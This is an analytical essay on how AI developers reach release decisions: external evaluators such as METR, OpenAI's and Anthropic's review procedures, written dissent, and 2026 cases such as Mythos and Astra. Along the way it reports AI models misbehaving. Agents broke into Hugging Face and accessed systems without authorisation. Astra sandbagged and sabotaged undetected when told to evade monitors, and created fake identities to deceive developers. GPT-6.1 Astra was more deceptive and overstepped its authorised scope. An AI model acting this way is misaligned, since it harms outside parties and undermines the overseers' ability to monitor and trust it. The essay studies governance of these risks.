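A committee that asked only "Is the risk very low?" would have recorded a yes. By assessing separate dimensions, METR showed that the developer had not justified its answer. This matters because a company that reuses a weak argument for a later model may be wrong. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November.

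### Did METR's staff judge separately?

METR's reviews of the two sabotage reports describe its dealings with Anthropic in detail but don't disclose whether its staff recorded separate views before discussing them. Each review gives one grade per claim. The staff may have written down their own scores first, or one person may have drafted the grades for the others to check.

In 2025, Anthropic also sent METR an internal team's draft review shortly after the risk report, and METR received a similar draft in 2026. An internal review can reveal problems that outside reviewers would miss, but it can also bias their judgement towards its conclusions. METR could have limited this bias by having each reviewer record a first judgement before opening the internal review.

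### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's access and freedom to publish have grown unevenly. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could veto publication, though it only had METR reword one minor point. METR (2026) noted in June that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post about tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks to test its monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

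In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

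OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators a month later. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes many of the terms:

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against the company | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
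| Transluce | A six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings as the work progresses |
| METR | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a broader study of its monitoring still under negotiation | Terms not quoted |

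Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics compare these terms with a promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. Mother Jones objects that each evaluator has different terms, and that OpenAI has the final say on much of what they investigate.

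OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. According to ITPro, OpenAI says the access will let evaluators find failures it had not anticipated.

Anthropic's terms are more generous but still raise concerns. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic chose its reviewer, METR. CNA also reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became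 more flexible.

Too little time on site can also weaken a review. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to Mother Jones, they had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

Spending more time inside a company makes separate judgement harder, because evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for months will hear what those staff think of the model. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Each evaluator could score the written safety case before arriving and again before leaving. Six METR employees with the same access to the same documents would be well placed to try this, but the companies' announced terms don't require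 it.

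## How do AI companies decide on a release today?

Outside evaluators can find faults in a safety case, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal group gives advice, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can delay a release. OpenAI's documents describe these roles fairly clearly but give much less detail about how the advisers reach a view, and they don't show whether the advisers judge a case separately or follow whoever speaks first.

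### OpenAI's advisers and decision-makers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI can overrule its advisory group, just as the FDA can overrule its advisory committees. But unlike FDA advisers, who don't work for the drug's maker, everyone in OpenAI's group works for the company that wants to release the model.

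The advice depends heavily on which risk threshold a model has reached. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm and needs them during development as well.

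OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, explains how it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI decides in advance what level of test performance would suggest that a model has crossed it. The company treats each test result as the least the model can do, because better tools or prompts might improve its performance. If the result is worrying, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI makes the final decision about the threshold through a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence.

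OpenAI's framework resembles the Mediating Assessments Protocol, in which a board settles separate ratings before it considers the whole. But the protocol first has each board member consider each rating individually, and OpenAI's framework does not specify whether the people who make the holistic judgement do anything similar.

If OpenAI decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, it documents why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. This document is the closest to a safety case among the release documents that OpenAI describes. The governance framework does not specify who writes this document. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform it "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI can decide when it needs outside advice.

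The board holds some of the power to block a release. In 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent, with the power to delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the right to halt a release.

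The committee can use its power to halt a release only if it hears about a problem in time. If it only reads in a summary that the advisers were satisfied, it may never learn that one of them had a serious doubt. The committee needs the individual judgements, or at least a list of the unresolved objections.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends ending the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would stop leaders from ignoring a warning, but it would also make an advisory group the decision-maker. Its members might then face more pressure to approve a model, since nobody else could release it. A smaller change would be to let leaders overrule the group only in writing, with a copy to the board committee.

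### A review before each stage

OpenAI's November 2026 post places the safety reviews mentioned in the first section between three stages: research, internal use and external release.

The evidence that matters most changes as a model moves from research to wider use. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure that the model will behave well. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on good behaviour and on controls built into the product. At each stage, reviewers consider whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

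A fixed list of dimensions could work for all three stages, but the pass marks would have to differ by stage. A model that behaves unreliably might be acceptable in a sealed test environment and unacceptable in a product that can send emails. Reviewers would also need to score how far the protections depend on each other, because two safeguards that fail for the same reason are little better than one. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on isolation alone.

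The advisers' role in these reviews is less clear. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, but the post does not specify which decisions reach either body or who carries out the required safety review.

OpenAI has also recently reorganized the teams that do this work. In July 2026, its head of safety systems left, and the company placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. In August, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands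 AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

The governance framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it, so its description of roles may be out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI was also looking that month to revise the Preparedness Framework.

### Written dissent before training

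OpenAI's most specific rules on disagreement apply to training. On 28 September 2026, the company published guidelines for the safety documents it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

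A detailed account by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the main steps:

1. The company prepares a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent.
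4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

The Safety and Security Committee has access to the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run. The senior leader's performance review also includes safety.

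A compulsory dissent would have helped the security engineer on the committee described earlier. If his assignment had been to find faults, he would have had less reason to play down his doubt, and the head of research would have had to reply in writing. The approvers would then have seen both the doubt and the answer.

But one dissenter has only one person's expertise, and the training team's risk rating could anchor people's judgment. OpenAI could reduce both problems by giving several people a copy of the case without the rating and asking each to write down their doubts separately.

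The three vetoes may provide less protection than they appear to. Suppose each approver has a 40% chance of noticing a serious gap. If the three judge separately and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If the second and third sign because the first has signed, the chance is only 40%. The file would contain three signatures in both cases. Vetoes can also block sound cases. If each approver wrongly objects to 5% of them, and these errors are independent, the three would stop about 14%.

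OpenAI's reporting lines could make it harder for approvers to judge independently. After the July reorganisation, the interim head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reported to Glaese. If both reviewed the same training run, one approver would be the other's manager. The reorganisation could also improve decisions, because Chen wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly. Early involvement can let them fix problems before anyone has to use a veto.

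In thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but would ideally extend the veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that power isn't concentrated at one level of management. An engineer who works on the tests every day may well know about a fault that three executives have missed.

These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. The company could use the same steps for a release, but it has not announced that it does.

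### Five questions about OpenAI's procedures

The table compares the governance framework, which covers releases, with the September guidelines, which cover training. "Not disclosed" means the answer isn't in the published description.

| | Release | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Are dimensions fixed in advance? | Partly: risk categories and test levels are fixed, but the final judgement is holistic | Partly: the case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring |
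| Do reviewers score separately? | Not disclosed | The dissenter assesses the risk independently; not disclosed for the approvers |
| Is the speaking or voting order set? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Does the company record dissent? | Not disclosed | Yes, with a written reply |
| Does it publish the result? | Partly: it publishes details of its risk assessments when a model launches | Not disclosed for the safety case; findings about serious incidents are to be public |

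OpenAI may do more than it discloses. For example, its Safety Advisory Group could be collecting private scores before every meeting. The company could easily clarify this by publishing a blank score sheet and the agenda for a typical review, neither of which would reveal anything about a model.

Publishing the scores themselves is harder. Reviewers who expect to be named publicly might choose answers that are safer for them, and some of their reasons would describe security weaknesses. A company could instead publish the number of reviewers, the range of scores on each dimension and how many objections remained open at release. Readers could then tell whether everyone approved a model or it only narrowly passed.

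Published reports can also become outdated. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on each of its most capable models covered by EU law. It does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though many people may keep using the older one.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Before deployment, they had to share their decision, the underlying report and any internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. A dissenting comment could therefore reach people above the chief executive.

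Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, made regular risk reports the main statement of Anthropic's safety argument. An internal team has written its own reviews of these reports, and METR has graded the reports' claims on fixed dimensions and published the results. The public can therefore learn more about METR's disagreements with Anthropic than about disagreements among the people who made the decision.

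Version 3 also weakened Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company came to think that pausing while others continued could let less careful developers set the pace. The Future of Life Institute praises the policy's detail and its commitment to outside audits, but urges Anthropic to restore the pause commitments and replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Without a firm rule to pause, release decisions depend more on the quality of the decision-makers' judgement.

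The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the public launch of any model that reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The launch can go ahead only if the appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. The levels are defined by type of risk, which determines part of what reviewers must consider.

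The February 2025 version allowed one or more of three bodies to approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell who had the final say on a particular model. The six reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case also could not establish whether anyone had used it to decide on deployment.

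Neither company's 2025 policy described reviewers scoring separately or speaking in a set order. Both have internal procedures that they don't publish, so the omission is weak evidence about what happens in their meetings.

### How much do company policies promise?

Companies have promised some kind of oversight for years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a feature that early policies shared, which meant that companies intended to set up internal and external checks on whether they followed their policies.

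In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues examined such promises in more detail by rating the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process, including decision-making and oversight. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

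The last figure may be the most useful, because it shows that even the highest-scoring company could improve a lot by copying its competitors. A framework combining the best parts of all twelve would still lack nearly half of what the researchers looked for.

The ratings apply to written commitments, so a company with a careful but unpublished review procedure would get no credit for it. The overall scores also combine oversight with many other subjects, so they are a poor guide to how well a particular release committee works.

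### What the law requires

California and the European Union both require companies to explain how they make release decisions, but neither specifies how a committee should reach its view.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the company's internal governance and use of outside assessors. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

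A company could meet these requirements by describing an ordinary meeting at which the head of research speaks first. But a company has to follow the procedure it publishes, so one that promised separate scores in its framework could face a penalty for skipping them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the decision itself in more detail. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and do not proceed if a model exceeds it. They send the AI Office a report in which they justify the decision to go ahead, give the conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain how they made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. They must also use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

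The code clearly influenced OpenAI's governance framework, in which the company promises a documented justification in very similar terms. OpenAI also gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight for EU purposes. The AI Office could learn more about a release decision than the public does, because OpenAI publishes only part of what it submits.

The code requires a company to explain how it made its decision, and that explanation would be a natural place for evidence that people judged the safety case separately. A company could report that seven people scored the case before meeting, that two changed their scores afterwards, and why. The current wording would probably also allow it to report only that the responsible executives discussed the evidence and agreed.

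Other requirements may follow. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI wrote that its work with outside evaluators supports its commitment, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to independent assessments of its safety controls. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and accused it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for AI safety standards by early 2027. A shared standard could define a minimum record for every release decision, which no company has much reason to adopt alone.

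### Can employees disagree safely?

A form with a box for dissent is of little use if people are afraid to fill it in or if nobody acts on what they write. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

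These two people spoke up, and the right people heard them, but no procedure required anyone to deal with the warning before the tests continued. The September guidelines would create such a procedure for training runs, if the approvers take the written dissent seriously.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the time it published those guidelines. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also taken part in the investigation.

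Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's board committee and advisory groups, that they had followed the working norms of the time. They said that the company had encouraged staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to do so. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month could lead to dismissal the next, nobody would know what was allowed.

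OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said there was a breach of trust beyond what the letter covered, but did not describe it. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private.

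The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi, reported that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Mowshowitz, the researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for their safety advocacy and used the information policy as a pretext. He points out that "mishandling information" could mean anything from a technicality to something no company could tolerate.

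The public evidence does not show which account is right. An employer can have a good reason to dismiss a critic, or it can use a minor breach as an excuse. Other employees are affected less by the true reason than by what they believe it was. A reviewer who suspects that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues for criticising it may give a doubtful safety case a 6 instead of a 3, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

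The two sides agree on some remedies. The researchers asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning and support open discussion with other safety researchers. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. In their letter, the researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help whichever account is true, because employees would know what they may share.

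The law protects only some kinds of disclosure. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who used it informed. This part of the law would not protect someone who took a concern only to an outside safety organisation. Under the EU code, companies should likewise not retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities.

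Legal protection also doesn't suit everyday disagreement. A reviewer who thinks a test was too easy has not discovered a substantial danger to the public. She wants to give a low score without harming her relationship with her manager.

David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and has since left the company, thinks the main problem is culture. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him saying the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

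Structured independent assessment can make routine disagreement easier, because everyone has to give a score and a low one is not treated as defiance. But a reviewer's manager should not be able to see who gave which score, and the leader in charge of a model should have no say in the pay or promotion of the people who review it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, that leader's performance review depends partly on safety. The published accounts do not identify who reviews the performance of the employee who writes the dissent.

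## Do independent assessments change release decisions?

Nobody has shown that structured independent assessment changed an AI company's release decision. The best evidence from another field is about the FDA, which usually decides the way its advisers vote, but the advisers may have little influence on those decisions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed, restricted or cancelled the release of several models. They mostly cited test results and security incidents as reasons, and nobody has publicly cited reviewers' scores as one.

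### What would count as a change?

A procedure changes a release decision if the company would have decided differently without the procedure. Nobody can observe both decisions, and this counterfactual problem affects all the evidence in this section.

Suppose the committee from the first section had scored separately, and the security engineer had given test B a 3 because of his doubt. The company might then have done any of these things:

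- refused to release the model
- released it only to vetted customers
- spent two weeks rerunning test B, then released the same model
- rewritten the safety case and released the model on the original date

Only the refusal reverses a decision to release. The restriction is a smaller change, though it may prevent most of the harm. The two-week delay matters if the company would have cancelled the release after a bad result. The rewritten document does not change the decision. For example, METR's criticism led Anthropic to revise its risk reports, but the public was already using the models those reports covered.

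A changed decision isn't necessarily a better one, because a company might mistakenly refuse to release a safe model. To find out whether decisions improve, researchers would need to know which models were dangerous, and companies rarely learn that about a model they never release.

### The FDA and its advisers

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 committee meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. At 215 of them, a majority voted for or against approving a new drug. The table shows how often the FDA did what the committee recommended.

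| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee voted yes, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee voted no, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. By 2022, the FDA had approved a third of the drugs its advisers voted against, so a negative vote was often followed by a delay rather than a permanent refusal. Among approved drugs, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. New evidence may have appeared during the longer wait, so the FDA did not necessarily overrule its advisers in all 20 cases. But it usually approved these drugs without asking the committee again.

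*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) covered medical devices as well as drugs, across 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases.

The pattern was different for products already in use. According to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, 27 of the meetings concerned safety measures such as a new warning or a withdrawal. A year after 12 of those meetings, the FDA had still not taken a measure that its advisers had supported. Daval and colleagues allowed more time and found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26 safety votes, so it may often have been slow rather than unwilling. If AI companies behave similarly, a reviewer who finds a fault after release may wait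 much longer for action than one who finds it before.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the close match. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee in a way that favours the decision it wants.

Two bodies that never communicated would still often agree, because they would be judging the same evidence. If each reached the right answer 93% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree in 0.93² + 0.07², or about 87%, of cases. The FDA's rate of agreement with its committees on new drugs was almost the same, at 86% after one year.

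Disagreements between the FDA and its advisers are easier to interpret than agreements. The FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted against it almost unanimously, so their advice did not determine that decision. But if the FDA leaned towards approval and its advisers changed its mind, the records would look the same as if everyone had had doubts from the start. The FDA approved four of the five products on which the committee tied, which hints slightly at what it does without a clear recommendation, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern.

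The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to a committee. Daval and colleagues cite a study that found the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The agreement rate is therefore based on a selection of drugs that changed over time.

An earlier study found that the FDA went against its committees on 28% of new drugs between 1997 and 2006, when members still voted in turn. For 2010 to 2021, when they voted simultaneously, Daval and colleagues found that the figure was 14% after one year. The FDA may have found simultaneous votes more convincing, but the two studies may have counted disagreements differently, and the mix of drugs had changed.

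### The Challenger teleconference

Even a written objection may not reach the people making the decision. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA in a teleconference that cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. The company recommended in writing against launching if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous launch.

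NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it. The most senior of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to support the launch, and the engineers had no vote. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. That judgement is plausible, though the commission made it knowing how the flight had ended.

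A score sheet could fail in the same way if managers can replace the reviewers' scores with their own and report only the new scores to their superiors. However, people remember this objection because the engineers were right. Researchers have paid far less attention to objections that managers overruled before successful launches, so one disaster can't show how often managers are wrong to overrule an engineer.

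### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited set of partners for defensive security work and withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision mainly to the model's hacking skills. In tests, Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

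Anthropic said in a footnote that its formal safety policy did not require the restriction. Under that policy, it had assessed the risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic restricted the release because of a different danger, so a committee that scored only the risks in the policy might have approved a general release, even if its members had worked independently.

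One formal review did precede a decision. In February, for the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check an early version's alignment before staff could use it widely. The model passed, and the review delayed internal use by about a day. Anthropic also reported problems in its own safety processes that it found only after staff had begun using the model.

Anthropic did not name the people who made the release decision. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, sees this as a reminder that the public depends on the discretion of a small number of executives. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* adds a commercial explanation, that a shortage of computing power probably also shaped the decision. Its evidence is circumstantial, such as the fact that Anthropic had just stopped customers from using their subscriptions with outside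 agent software. Both explanations could be true, since a company that can't serve millions of users loses less by restricting access.

The restriction turned out to be temporary and conditional. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general access would require safeguards that no developer had yet built. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version with new safeguards, Fable 5, followed in June, less than three months after the original announcement. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. He was presumably counting from around the time staff began using it in February.

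Outsiders had little chance to influence the first decision. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some partners had access well before 7 April, when Anthropic published its analysis of the model's risks. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reports that the company later withdrew these models following a US export control order, so the cause of that change is easy to identify.

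### The slowdown on Astra

A rule set in advance helped slow development of OpenAI's Astra model in August 2026. After internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

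OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July, so the rule was not the only cause. The break-in would have been a reason to tighten security even if Astra had scored well below the threshold.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

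OpenAI presented the slowdown as a company decision, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended it publicly. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, which suggests the government did not order the slowdown. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the test results and the incident, and did not mention reviewers' scores. A threshold for test results is fixed in advance, like the dimensions in a structured assessment, but applying it doesn't require several people to judge the evidence separately.

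Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but the company decided not to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The companies had different models, incidents and safeguards, so their different decisions are weak evidence about the effect of their review procedures.

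### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had critical hacking abilities, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to attack them 56% of the time and Astra never did.

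OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and it acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this worked less well for Astra than for Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

OpenAI released the model anyway on 3 September. It argued that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. It cited a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

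A separate reviewer might have spotted an undermining defeater here. If the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, a model that revealed less of its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The temptation test is less open to this objection because it recorded what the models did.

The aggregation rule would also have mattered. A committee that averaged its scores would probably have passed Astra easily, because almost everything else had improved. A minimum score for monitoring might have stopped it. OpenAI did not explain who weighed this loss against the gains, or whether anyone objected.

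Later evidence was less favourable. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 28 September. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The results are harder to interpret because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. A committee would have wanted to see them before the release, although they don't prove that the release was a mistake.

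### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The same day, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor.

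GPT-6.1 had become less likely to give up when a task got difficult, but OpenAI evidently did not let this improvement make up for the weaknesses. In practice, OpenAI seems to have treated staying within scope as a requirement, whereas it had accepted a loss in monitoring a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI's November post on managing risk comes closest to crediting a procedure with changing a release decision. OpenAI wrote that safety cases and demands for stronger evidence slow its releases, and named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. But it credited the requirements in general, not particular reviewers' judgements. It also didn't publish its safety case guidelines until the day it announced the cancellation, though it may have used drafts before then.

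OpenAI was under pressure both to hold the model back and to release it. News had recently emerged that one of its experimental models had accessed an Australian health database, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But OpenAI's developer conference was also the next day, and Jackson reports that users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. The company accepted a commercial cost, which counts against the view that bad test results never stop a launch. However, it plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so cancelling this version may only delay the product.

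### Does procedure matter if the developer decides?

A sceptic can argue that none of these decisions depended on anyone's scores. OpenAI's leaders can reject their advisers' recommendations or change the standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may adjust its requirements, subject to conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A low score may not delay a release for long if leaders can lower the standard when a competitor launches first.

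Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have made that decision itself. He expects rivals to take advantage of any delay, and wants governments to assess whether models are safe enough to release. Hatheway adds that a government review without consequences would not be meaningful oversight. On this view, better scoring inside the company distracts from the question of who should have power over releases.

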